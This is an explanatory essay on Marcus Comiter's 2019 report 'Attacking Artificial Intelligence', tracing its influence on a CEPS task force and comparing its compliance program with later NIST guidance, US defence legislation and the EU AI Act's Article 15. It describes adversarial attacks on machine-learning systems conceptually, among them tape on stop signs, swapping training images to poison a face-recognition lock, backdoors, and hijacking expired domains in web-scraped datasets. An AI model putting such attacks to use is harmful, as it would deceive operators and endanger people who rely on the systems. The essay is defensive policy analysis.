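# The reception and influence of Marcus Comiter's 2019 report "Attacking Artificial Intelligence"

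## What the 2019 report argued, and the policy writing it joined

Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report about deliberate attempts to make machine-learning systems fail, and about what governments should demand of the people who build and use such systems. The Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published it in August 2019. Comiter was then a non-resident fellow of the Center and a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, researching machine learning, wireless networks and security. He wrote for policymakers, industry leaders and the cybersecurity community, and assumed little technical knowledge.

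A machine-learning algorithm extracts the patterns that go with each label in a collection of examples (the training data) and stores them in a model, which then labels new cases. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately manipulate machine-learning systems and how to defend them. Comiter used his own term, "AI attack", for any purposeful manipulation meant to make an AI system malfunction. The attacker may want to cause damage, slip something past the system, or make its operators lose faith in it. For example, operators will eventually switch off a video alarm that treats every stray cat as a burglar.

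### Input attacks and poisoning attacks

In an input attack, which researchers often call evasion, the attacker changes what the system is looking at without altering the system itself. In Comiter's main example, developers train a self-driving car's model on a large set of photographs of stop signs, taken in different light and from many angles. The algorithm learns patterns of pixels that go with the label, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the four letters. The attacker works out which small change would disrupt those patterns and sticks a two-inch piece of white tape on an upper corner of a sign. Because the training photographs didn't include this tape, the model classifies the sign as a green light and the car drives on, though a human driver would still see a stop sign.

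The example is based on a real experiment by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, but the details vary in the retelling. Andrew Lohn (2020) cites the same experiment in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and says the car reads a 45 mph speed-limit sign. He adds that misreading a sign does not necessarily cause a crash. The car may still stop because its laser or radar detects crossing traffic, or because its makers programmed it never to cross a blind intersection at speed. Comiter's opening scenario, in which a terrorist paralyses a city's traffic with $1.50 worth of tape, assumes cars without such safeguards.

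The difficulty of an input attack depends on what the attacker has access to. An attacker with a copy of the model can use standard optimisation methods to find the right change to the input, and free software already did this in 2019. An attacker who has only the training data can train a substitute model and design the attack on that, since attacks often work across models. Without the training data, the attacker can gather similar data, or query the system through its public interface and learn from the answers. The last resort is trial and error, such as uploading altered versions of a banned picture until one gets through.

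Lohn's attack on a common image classifier took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. The classifier first labeled a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building, as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After changes that a human eye would struggle to notice, it labeled the photograph as a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Lohn had an exact copy of the model, and he concedes that forcing a particular wrong answer is harder without one.

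A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training or at least before the model is deployed. Comiter imagines a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker replaces some of the training pictures labelled "Alice" with pictures of Bob. The algorithm has no other information about either person, so it learns to identify Bob as Alice, and the lock later lets him in. A subtler attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger.

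An attacker can corrupt training data without handling it. If an air force trains a model on the radar signatures of enemy aircraft, the enemy can alter the aircraft to change those signatures. Comiter describes two other ways to corrupt a model. One is to attack the learning process, especially in federated learning, which trains small models on users' own devices and then merges them. A hostile user can then corrupt part of the merged model. The other is to hack into the system that stores the finished model and replace the model file with a corrupted one.

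### Why he thought no patch would come

Comiter gives three reasons for the weakness. First, the patterns a model learns are brittle. They work well on cases like the training data but can fail badly on cases that differ only a little, and an attacker has endless differences to choose from. Second, the model depends entirely on its data and has no background knowledge to check a false pattern against. Third, the most successful models, deep neural networks, are opaque, so even their owners have trouble telling an attack from an ordinary mistake.

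From this he concludes that these weaknesses differ from ordinary software bugs, which come from somebody's error and disappear when it is corrected. With the methods of his day, a system can be open to attack even if everyone has done the job properly, with clean data and an accurate model. He allows that researchers might one day find a technical solution to some of these problems, and he wants more funding for that research. In the meantime he hopes for hardening, meaning changes that make attacks harder but not impossible.

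Comiter also had to show that people outside laboratories would use these attacks, since the ones he describes are researchers' demonstrations. He argues by analogy with deepfakes, synthetic videos that took advanced computer science to invent but that amateurs were soon making with a simple app. He thought turning the existing attack software into a one-click tool would take a weekend. The analogy works well for creating an attack but less well for carrying it out because, as Lohn notes, how hard it is to get the attack in front of the victim and cause the intended harm varies from case to case.

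Comiter names five areas as the most exposed:

- Content filters, where an attack sets off no alarm because the forbidden picture simply goes through.
- The military, which loses equipment to the enemy with the models still on board, and whose branches are likely to share a few expensive datasets and therefore their weaknesses.
- Law enforcement, where small police departments buy ready-made systems from many vendors and have neither the market power to insist on security nor the staff to check it.
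- Human tasks handed to AI, such as driving or screening travellers at airports. He worried here about "monocultures", in which many firms rent one supplier's model and a single successful attack works against all of them.
- Civil society, where he turns the argument round.

In that last area, the attacker may be the one who deserves protection. Patterned glasses that defeat face recognition help a kidnapper hide from the police, but they could also help a Uighur Muslim in Xinjiang hide from the Chinese state. If researchers find a good defence against such attacks and publish it, repressive governments will get it too. Comiter does not claim to know whether that should stop the researchers.

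### The compliance program

Comiter did not expect a patch, so he focused on how people run the systems. His proposal, "AI Security Compliance", is a set of duties that apply throughout a system's life. They are meant to make attacks rarer and to limit the harm from those that succeed.

At the planning stage, an organisation carries out an AI suitability test, which decides how much AI a task should involve, from full autonomy through human oversight to none at all. It also checks whether an adversary could have tampered with the data it collected, who prepared the data, and what is missing. For critical systems, the default becomes not to share data. Comiter knew that this conflicted with federal policy, since the 2016 federal research plan called for agencies to share data openly and the Defense Department was building its AI effort on shared data and tools.

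At the implementation stage, operators protect their datasets, models and technical details as they would passwords, using encryption and controlled access. They also watch for signs that someone is preparing an attack, which can be hard to distinguish from legitimate use. A user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times may be a developer testing new software or an attacker looking for a version that the filter will miss.

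The mitigation stage deals with attacks that succeed. Operators write response plans in advance. A police force, for instance, would send an officer to a defaced stop sign at once, as it does to a broken traffic light. Operators also keep what Comiter calls shared vulnerability maps, which record which systems use the same data or models. When a dataset turns out to be corrupt, they should be able to see which other systems used it without starting an investigation.

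Comiter proposed making compliance mandatory for government uses of AI, with waivers where an attack could do no harm. Companies would also have to comply to sell AI to the government. In the private sector, compliance would be mandatory for high-risk uses and optional for the rest. Existing bodies would enforce it. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would run the military program, and the Justice Department would oversee compliance by police, tying grants to it if necessary. The Transportation Department or its road-safety agency would cover self-driving cars, and the Federal Trade Commission would cover other consumer products. Congress could legislate directly for social networks. Because nobody could promise immunity from attack, the standard would be reasonable effort. A firm that had done its suitability test in good faith might be treated more leniently after an attack.

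Comiter modeled his program on PCI compliance, the payment-card industry's security rules for businesses that handle card payments, but he did not develop the comparison. One important difference is that the card companies wrote the PCI rules and impose them by contract, whereas most of his program depends on public regulators choosing to act.

Comiter works one suitability test himself, for a filter that removes extremist content from a social network. The test has five questions.

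1. *Value.* The filter is valuable, because extremists recruit on these platforms.
2. *Ease of attack.* It is vulnerable. The attacker controls the file, can alter it invisibly, and can keep trying.
3. *Damage.* At worst the filter stops working, and the network is no worse off than if it had never had one.
4. *Opportunity cost.* He gives no separate answer, but one follows from the next question: without the filter, most of the material would stay up.
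5. *Alternatives.* Perhaps none, since nothing else copes with the volume of daily uploads.

So the network should use the filter, check regularly by hand whether anyone is evading it, and add human review when someone is. The example shows that a system can be easy to attack and still be worth using. But the third answer overlooks that a network that trusts its filter may employ fewer moderators than one that never had a filter, in which case an unnoticed failure leaves it worse off than having no filter. Comiter himself warns that filters are in many respects the only line of defence, and that a platform may not notice an attack until too late. He also lists content filters among the high-risk uses for which compliance should be mandatory, because attacks on them would have severe consequences for society. This is hard to reconcile with a suitability test that finds little collateral damage.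 The test measures harm against having no filter, while the mandate seems to measure it against a working filter, and he never says which baseline an organisation should use.

Comiter is more forthcoming about drawbacks, the worst of which is a conflict between security and fairness. People who want to check an AI system for bias usually ask its owners to publish the data, methods and model, or to open it to outside queries, and each of these steps helps an attacker. A system that advises courts on bail, for example, needs both protection and scrutiny. Comiter suggests letting a trusted third party audit such systems privately, which would keep the details secret but require the public to trust the auditor. He also concedes that one set of rules will not suit both start-ups and giant corporations well, that the technology changes fast, and that companies will call the burden undue or deny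 that their products are high-risk.

### The other early policy texts

Comiter's report was one of several policy texts on AI and security published in 2018 and 2019. In February 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues had published a long report on the malicious use of AI, which dealt mainly with AI as the attacker's weapon, whereas Comiter wrote about AI as the target. Other texts on AI as a target appeared within months of his. In October Sven Herpig (2019), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the points of attack for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. In November Rand Waltzman and Thomas Szayna (2019), both at the RAND Corporation, covered the military side in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*. They were answering a call for ideas from the co-chairs of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the US body that published its final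 report in 2021.

Other policy writing shared much of Comiter's diagnosis. Evasion and poisoning also appear in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the record of a workshop panel of researchers. Herpig, like Comiter, recalls that engineers built the internet without much thought for security and asks governments not to let that happen again. Both also mention glasses that fool a repressive state's cameras, though Herpig does so only in a footnote. Such overlap is to be expected among people reading the same technical papers, and Lohn's endnotes, for example, do not mention Comiter.

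None of these writers promised a general fix. Waltzman and Szayna thought that people could mitigate the vulnerabilities but not eliminate them, because operators can never be sure that a system learned what they set it to learn. Herpig called the attack surface "vast and partially uncontrollable", since much of the input comes from sources the defender does not control, and he wanted each operator to start by identifying its likely attacker. Lohn compared the flaws to those in hardware, which are harder to repair than flaws in software. He expected new defences to hold attackers off only briefly, and put his hopes in the surrounding system, with spare components and a human able to step in.

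The most encouraging results came from the National Academies panel. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, a computer scientist at Washington University, had tried to make programs that detect malicious PDF files harder to evade. His team generated disguised malware, added it to the training data, retrained the detector, and repeated the cycle. One detector became nearly 100 percent robust against a strong evasion tool, but it did worse on ordinary files. Another reached only about 70 percent, and rose to 100 once the team stopped its simulated attacker from altering the few features that the malware needs to work. This is real progress, but on a narrow problem, because it isn't obvious what the equivalent of those features would be for a stop sign. Vorobeychik left open whether the method would protect computer vision from attacks on physical objects.

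The same panel disagreed with Comiter about secrecy. He wanted critical datasets and models kept secret. Una-May O'Reilly of MIT assumed that adversaries with enough people and money can replicate any researcher's work, and Rao Kambhampati argued in the National Academies discussion that the way to avoid a false sense of security is to share models and try to break them. Comiter's report gives them some support, since he admits that an enemy can rebuild a perfectly guarded set of radar signatures by measuring its own aircraft. Secrecy still slows down attackers who have no such access, so it is easier to justify for some systems than for others, but his default rule for critical systems does not distinguish between them.

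Comiter and Lohn also disagreed about offence. Comiter saw an opportunity for the United States to attack its rivals' military AI, and thought the usual objection to hoarding a vulnerability was much weaker when there was no patch to withhold. Lohn judged that the benefits often would not outweigh the drawbacks, because the United States had the most to lose if such attacks became normal and because restraint might help the government win over the AI researchers it was courting.

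Comiter went further than any of them in proposing legal duties. The National Academies panellists discussed research and testing, not law. Herpig ended with a list of subjects for later recommendations, including security standards for particular domains. Lohn asked policymakers to weigh the risk case by case and proposed no mandatory program. Waltzman and Szayna came closest. They called for enforceable standards wherever machine learning affects public safety and welfare, to be developed around the AI standards work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they gave the proposal only one sentence and did not say what the standards should contain or which regulator would enforce them. Comiter had addressed both questions three months earlier, and had described how grant money might persuade a local police department to comply.

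## Who cited the report, and what they took from it

Comiter spelled out his proposals in more detail than other writers of the time, which makes borrowing from them easier to recognize. A text that names the report counts here as a citation. An adoption takes over the report's proposals and can be traced to them, for example through a footnote or copied wording. A parallel is a similar point with no known link to the report, such as Lohn's view that the weaknesses of machine learning are hard to fix. Parallels are not evidence of influence, and even a citation can be weak evidence, since writers often quote a report for an incidental detail.

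### The CEPS task force

The clearest case of adoption is *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), which took over several of Comiter's proposals, some nearly word for word. It is the final report of a task force that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), an independent research institute in Brussels, launched in autumn 2019.

Seventeen private organisations took part in the group, including Microsoft, Huawei, SAP, JP Morgan and Visa, along with eight EU institutions, five universities and think tanks, and two civil society organisations. The European Commission and the European Parliament had members, while NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sent observers. The group met four times and continued online until March 2021. Comiter was one of its eleven invited speakers, so members could have heard his ideas from him directly as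 well as read them in the report.

### How the task force described the problem

Pupillo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their overview of attacks on machine learning draws on Comiter. They take his definition of an attack, his division of attacks into input and poisoning attacks, and two of his diagrams. One diagram sorts input attacks by whether a person could notice the change and by whether the attacker alters a physical object or a digital file. It separates, for example, visible tape on a stop sign from a few invisibly altered pixels in an uploaded photograph. Pupillo and colleagues also repeat his comparison of data with Rome's roads, which Rome's enemies used against it. When they quote his stop-sign example, they convert his two inches of tape to five centimetres inside the quotation marks.

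Comiter supplied their introduction to the subject, but much of the technical detail came from other people. They reproduce a Microsoft list of eleven ways in which people can deliberately make machine learning fail, which is broader than Comiter's scheme. For example, it includes working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which falls outside his definition of an AI attack because it steals information without making the system malfunction. They also use a threat model by Martin Dion of the security company Kudelski, another of the invited speakers. It covers a system layer by layer, from the hardware and the data to the conditions in which the system operates.

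The CEPS report gives two different answers on whether the problem can be fixed. Pupillo and colleagues first agree with Comiter that no software patch will stop an attack with a doctored stop sign. A few pages later, in the part based on Dion's threat model, they suggest that better algorithms could prevent several attacks, including that one, by analysing the image more broadly and noticing what the attacker has added. They report no test of this idea. Comiter's claim was only about the methods of his day, so the two passages are compatible if such algorithms did not yet exist, but Pupillo and colleagues do not say so.

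Some other borrowings are less careful. Pupillo and colleagues closely follow a sentence from Comiter's executive summary without a footnote. They contrast AI attacks with attacks that exploit mistakes in code, and then write that AI attacks "fundamentally expand the set of entities" that people can use for cyberattacks. They repeat the phrase some twenty pages later, again without a footnote. This is probably an oversight, since they credit him openly elsewhere, and the copied wording is as useful as a citation for tracing his influence.

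Pupillo and colleagues also quote Comiter out of context. He wrote that cheap, powerful computers let almost anyone run the algorithms needed to craft an attack on an AI system. They quote this passage in a chapter on malicious uses of AI, where they discuss how criminals and hostile groups can use AI against other targets. Cheap hardware may well help with both kinds of attack, but Comiter was writing about attacks on AI systems.

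A quotation from Comiter about content filters fits its new context better. Mariarosaria Taddeo of the University of Oxford, who sat on the task force's advisory board, contributed a section on why people should not trust AI systems in cybersecurity. By trust she means handing over a task without supervising how it is done. That is reasonable only if one can estimate how likely the system is to behave as expected, which would require testing it against every possible alteration of its inputs, and there are far too many. A good record isn't enough either, because an attack may be dormant or may have gone unnoticed. Taddeo's example of such a hidden failure is Comiter's content filter, which sets off no alarm.

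She concludes that standards should aim for reliability, which involves continuous control, instead of trustworthiness. Among other measures, she suggests running a clone of the system in a controlled environment and comparing the two. This could reveal tampering with the deployed model. It is less clear that it would help with Comiter's filter, because an identical copy shown the same disguised picture would make the same mistake.

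### The recommendations

The task force made seventeen recommendations, the last six about securing AI systems. Recommendations 12, 16 and 17 contain proposals that Comiter had made two years earlier.

| Comiter's proposal | Pupillo and colleagues' version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A suitability test weighing value, ease of attack, damage, opportunity cost and alternatives | Recommendation 12 promotes a test with the same five parts | Comiter also wanted operators to test systems already in use |
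| Audits by a trusted third party instead of open publication | Recommendation 16 encourages such audits | The task force also wants models to be fully auditable at the point of failure |
| Response plans for likely attacks | Recommendation 17 suggests an incident-response plan | The task force adds that policymakers should support the sharing of good practice |
| Shared vulnerability maps, which policymakers should require | Recommendation 17 suggests a similar map | The map becomes voluntary |

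The suitability test is the easiest of the report's ideas to trace in later work. In their policy chapter, Pupillo and colleagues describe Comiter's compliance program, single out the test as its most interesting part, and go through its five questions, citing him in footnotes. They keep his point that the result need not be a simple yes or no. They also share his concern that companies adopt AI in the name of innovation when something else would work as well.

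Pupillo and colleagues also suggest applying a principle from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to whole AI systems. Under the GDPR, an organisation must state the purposes for which it collects personal data and may not then use the data in ways incompatible with them. Similarly, an AI system's operator would declare in advance what the system is for, and an auditor could later compare its results and security risks with that purpose. This would help to expose a later change of use, which a single test before deployment can miss.

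Recommendation 17 names no source for the map, but its wording is close to Comiter's. Both texts recommend a map showing "how the compromise of one asset" or system affects others. Comiter wanted "rapid" maps, ready before an attack. The task force left out this requirement, although it is the main reason for having a map.

Comiter wanted third-party audits to ease the conflict between security and fairness. Pupillo and colleagues quote him on this, but they also wanted audits to help with enforcement. Many national data protection authorities lacked the money and staff for the work that the GDPR brought them, and no authority could follow every aspect of AI security in every firm. Outside auditors could take on some of that work. Comiter assigned enforcement to existing agencies and did not discuss whether they could afford it.

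The biggest change is that Comiter wanted legal duties, whereas these three recommendations only promote, encourage or suggest measures. Pupillo and colleagues do say in the policy chapter that the suitability test "could be mandated", but recommendation 12 names no regulator or penalty.

Recommendation 2, which is stricter, is to enforce security requirements when public bodies buy AI systems. This resembles Comiter's rule for companies that sell AI to the government. But when Pupillo and colleagues discuss using procurement this way, their footnote cites the legal scholar Michael Veale. The resemblance is therefore better seen as a parallel than as a borrowing, even though their report borrows a lot from Comiter elsewhere.

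### Objections inside the task force

Even these milder proposals met resistance. According to a footnote to recommendation 12, some participants doubted whether the suitability test was feasible. They argued that organisations were adopting AI so quickly that testing every system would stifle innovation. Pupillo and colleagues do not identify the objectors.

Comiter had already answered this objection by proposing that compliance be optional for lower-risk uses, to avoid disrupting innovation. Recommendation 12 includes no such exemption, so the task force ran into a problem that his proposal had largely avoided. Even under his proposal, though, somebody would have to decide which uses are high-risk, and he expected companies to argue about that.

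Another footnote records concerns about the feasibility and cost of recommendation 16's demand that models be fully auditable when they fail, with the information available for later analysis, for example by courts. That demand goes beyond what Comiter had proposed. Exempting low-risk uses would spare many firms the expense, but not a hospital or a carmaker whose system is clearly high-risk. Comiter's only comment on such costs is that regulators must balance security against the burden on those they regulate.

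### Secrecy and publication

Pupillo and colleagues also cite Comiter when they discuss whether AI researchers should publish everything. In ordinary cybersecurity, someone who finds a flaw can tell the manufacturer privately and delay publication until there is a patch, which the manufacturer generally knows how to make. Delay helps the manufacturer much less with attacks on AI, because the weakness is already public and there is no known fix. The harder decision may be whether to publish a defence once somebody finds one. On this point they quote Comiter's warning that disclosing a protective technique has effects beyond a country's own borders.

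Pupillo and colleagues were more wary of secrecy than Comiter, whose default for critical systems was not to share data. They say that organisations should consider restrictions, especially for critical applications, but urge "extreme caution" about limiting the publication of research, because openness helps people find flaws and biases. Their Recommendation 3 encourages sharing data to train cybersecurity models. Comiter's rule had clashed with US policy on open data, and it would have met a similar obstacle in Europe, because the EU considered data sharing necessary for building its own AI industry.

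This adoption was in a think tank's advice, not in law. The European Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021, before the CEPS report appeared in May, so the finished report cannot have shaped that draft. Commission officials had taken part in the task force and could have brought ideas back earlier, but their attendance does not show that they did.

### Christo Wilson and the term "AI attack"

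Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gave the earliest known response within weeks of publication. In the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), he called the report "a pretty decent report" and the problems in it "very real". He agreed that machine learning is surprisingly brittle, and gave the example of a researcher whose odd-looking sunglasses made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for a celebrity. He added that researchers were putting as much work into hardening systems as into finding new attacks, though both efforts were at an early stage. His short comments endorse Comiter's diagnosis but don't address the compliance program.

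His one objection was to the term "AI attack". He said that specialists used the term "adversarial learning", and that a reader who searched for it would find all the relevant academic literature, while a search for Comiter's term would find nothing. This matters because the report was addressed to policymakers, who may well want to read further. The report may also have lost some readers, since people searching for the established term were less likely to find it.

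The term "AI attack" is also ambiguous, a weakness Wilson did not mention. It can mean an attack on an AI system or an attack carried out with one. Comiter clearly defined it as an attack on AI, but a quotation does not always include the definition. This may be why his remark about cheap computers appears in the CEPS chapter on malicious uses of AI.

Official writers mostly kept to the researchers' vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put "adversarial machine learning" in the title of a 2019 document on terminology. Lohn cites that document and himself writes of evasion and data poisoning. The Commission's draft AI Act used "data poisoning" and "adversarial examples". The CEPS report is a partial exception. In their glossary, Pupillo and colleagues describe data poisoning and backdoors as types of "AI attack", but they also include an entry for "adversarial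 example".

### Other possible uses

A brief search for the title of Comiter's report found only two responses, Wilson's comment and the CEPS report. The search did not cover congressional hearings, defence journals, press archives, academic citation counts, or the reference lists of papers by NIST, ENISA, the Congressional Research Service, RAND, NATO and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Comiter may have had readers in any of these places, and a thorough check of the reference lists would be the quickest way to find out.

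## How its proposal compares with later US and EU rules

Most parts of Comiter's compliance program have a counterpart in later US or EU rules. No known citation or shared wording links these rules to his report, so they are only parallels. They also fall short of the legal duties he wanted. The US texts closest to his proposals are voluntary, and the binding ones apply mainly to the government and its suppliers. An EU law requires protection against data poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), but this requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and does not directly cover some of the uses that worried him most.

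### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The main American text is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a guide for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Congress ordered it in 2020, and NIST wrote it after public consultation. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Comiter, by contrast, wanted regulators to write specific tests for the fields that needed closer oversight.

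NIST names "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, and lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. It defines security largely as preventing unauthorised access and use. That definition fits model theft better than it fits putting tape on a stop sign to fool a car, which requires no access to the car's computer. NIST's definition of resilience fits the stop sign attack better because it includes adversarial use of a model.

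NIST covers the attacks themselves in a separate reference work, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It includes Comiter's two types, evasion and poisoning, along with privacy breaches and the abuse of generative models. It is also voluntary, but Vassilev and colleagues intend it to inform other standards and practice guides, so its vocabulary could end up in binding rules indirectly.

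The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have published more practical advice with allied agencies. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. It recommends tightly controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and logging the system's inputs and outputs. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends tracking where data came from and using cryptographic checks to detect changes to it.

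The second guide also describes an attack that Comiter's data checks could miss. Many large training datasets are lists of links to web pages. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put new content at the old address, which changes what later users of the dataset download. Comiter's questions mostly concern how data is collected and prepared, but this attack happens after the people who compiled the dataset have finished checking it.

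NIST has since been fitting AI into its general cybersecurity guidance. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which applies its existing cybersecurity framework to AI. *SAFE-AI*, from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, offers a method for choosing among NIST's existing security controls according to the threats an AI system faces. The reasoning, given on NIST's *AI Research* page, is that some risks to AI systems are the same as those to other software. Comiter had argued that existing cybersecurity and policy tools could not solve the problem. Ordinary security can protect files from theft, so the two positions are compatible there, but an organisation that relies only on ordinary controls would still be exposed to attacks such as tape on a stop sign.

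### Binding rules for the government and its suppliers

In December 2025 Congress moved towards Comiter's rule for government suppliers, at least in defence, through section 1513 of the annual defence authorisation act. The section, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering by adversaries and the theft of systems or data. It covers training data, source code and model weights, all of which Comiter had called "soft" assets in need of protection. The Secretary must then change the procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

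Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, and contractors have no new duties under it until the Secretary acts. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security benefits. This resembles Comiter's question about the opportunity cost to an organisation of not using AI at all, but Congress was concerned with what the country loses by imposing security rules.

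The statute gives good reason to doubt that Congress took the idea from Comiter. It requires the framework to draw on NIST's 800 series of security publications and extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect government information. As far as feasible, extra requirements aimed at the most capable attackers must suit all the department's software, with special components for highly capable AI where necessary. Congress also gave priority to the AI systems that such attackers would most want. Comiter worried about those too, but his examples include cheap, ordinary systems that an attacker could fool without stealing anything.

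The Pentagon began the first phase of CMMC in November 2025 and planned to require third-party certification in the second. In July 2026 it halted the second phase and started a 60-day review, keeping self-assessments but dropping the third-party requirement, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Contractors must still protect government information under an older procurement clause, the DoD CIO notes on the program's official page.

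The pause matters for AI because the Pentagon is supposed to build the AI framework into CMMC, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). If the pause lasts, the department may have to rely on contractors' own assessments of their AI security. Comiter's program has a similar weakness because organisations conduct their own suitability tests, although he expected them to be able to justify their answers to an auditor.

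Section 1512 covers the department's own systems. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Secretary had 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a security policy covering the whole life of an AI system. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and prompt injection, in which a language model follows hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary also had to report to Congress by 31 August on existing practices and their gaps. Comiter would have given this work to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon folded into a larger office in 2022.

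Another part of the same act requires a Pentagon team to produce a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). It may become the closest binding American equivalent of the suitability test, at least for the military. Congress did not ask for a list of high-risk uses, so the team will have to decide how strict to be with each use. In October 2026, senators from both parties introduced another bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors but provide only voluntary guidance (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

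In April 2025, the White House budget office gave civilian agencies their own rules in memorandum M-25-21. It requires them to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its expected benefits and risks, and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum allows waivers when following a rule would increase risk or obstruct critical work, whereas Comiter proposed them for systems that an attack could not make harmful.

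None of these federal texts requires a company to secure a high-risk AI system that it does not supply to the government. The executive branch has shown little interest in going further. A June 2026 executive order promoted AI for cyber defence but rejected the idea that security requires licensing AI development, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

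The EU's AI Act imposes duties on private companies. Under Article 15, a high-risk AI system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider, usually the system's developer, must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including the poisoning of data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

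The article therefore covers both input attacks and poisoning attacks. The measures it requires need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which is close to Comiter's standard of reasonable effort. The penalties are much more definite than his. A large provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When authorities set a fine, they consider what protective measures the company had in place, much as Comiter wanted regulators to be lenient with firms that had made an honest effort.

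The Commission's April 2021 draft, published before the CEPS report, asked only for measures to prevent and control data poisoning and adversarial examples. The European Parliament and the member states' governments added detection and response in later negotiations. These additions resemble the later stages of Comiter's program, and the CEPS report came out early enough to have influenced them. But NIST's general cybersecurity framework had listed protection, detection and response as separate functions since 2014, so legislators could have added them without either report.

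These duties do not apply yet. The Act's high-risk systems are either uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, or AI in products already covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Duties for the Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

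One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law's requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament timeline. A provider can prepare for Article 15 without a standard, but it must judge for itself which defences against adversarial examples are appropriate.

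The Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Comiter wanted operators to test existing systems too, and to take some of the most vulnerable offline until they had updated them.

### The program part by part

The table sets each part of Comiter's program beside its nearest later equivalents, all of them parallels.

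| Part of the program | Nearest US text | Nearest part of the AI Act | Main difference from Comiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability test | NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), voluntary | Article 9, risk management | EU providers need not consider alternatives to AI |
| Data checks | NSA and CISA data guidance, voluntary | Article 10, data governance | Article 10 is mainly about quality and bias |
| Protection of data and models | Section 1513, binding once in procurement rules | Article 15, and Article 55 for the most powerful general-purpose models | Neither makes secrecy the default for critical data |
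| Detection | Section 1512, binding on the Defense Department | Articles 12 and 15, logs and detection measures | Neither specifically requires a watch for attackers' trial runs |
| Response plans | NIST, voluntary | Articles 15 and 73, response measures and incident reports | EU reporting depends on harm, not on an attack |
| Shared vulnerability maps | NIST, voluntary inventory of systems | No close equivalent | No duty to record shared data and models |
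| Mandates | Defence contractors and federal agencies | Public and private high-risk uses | The US texts leave out most private uses, and the Act leaves out the military |

The closest match to the suitability test is in the Core, the part of NIST's framework that lists what an organisation should do. An organisation first studies a system's purpose, benefits, costs and likely effects, then makes an initial "go/no-go decision". It later tests the system, including its security, and decides again whether to proceed. It should also consider "viable non-AI alternative systems" and reassess the business value of systems it already uses. Four of Comiter's five questions have some equivalent in the Core, but NIST spreads these among dozens of other items and has no item on what would be lost by not using AI.

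This overlap is weak evidence of influence. NIST adapted its account of risk from an international risk-management standard published in 2018, a year before Comiter's report. Anyone applying such a standard to AI would probably ask about benefits, likelihood and damage. The question about non-AI alternatives is more distinctive, but hardly unique to Comiter.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not require them to consider whether a simpler method would do. The legislators banned a few uses of AI outright, whereas Comiter left most decisions about whether to use AI to the organisation concerned.

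Article 10 covers several of Comiter's questions about data. Providers must examine where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what is missing. The article has no direct counterpart to his other two questions, whether an adversary could have manipulated the data and whether the adversary knew it was being collected. Article 15 partly fills that gap with its measures against data poisoning.

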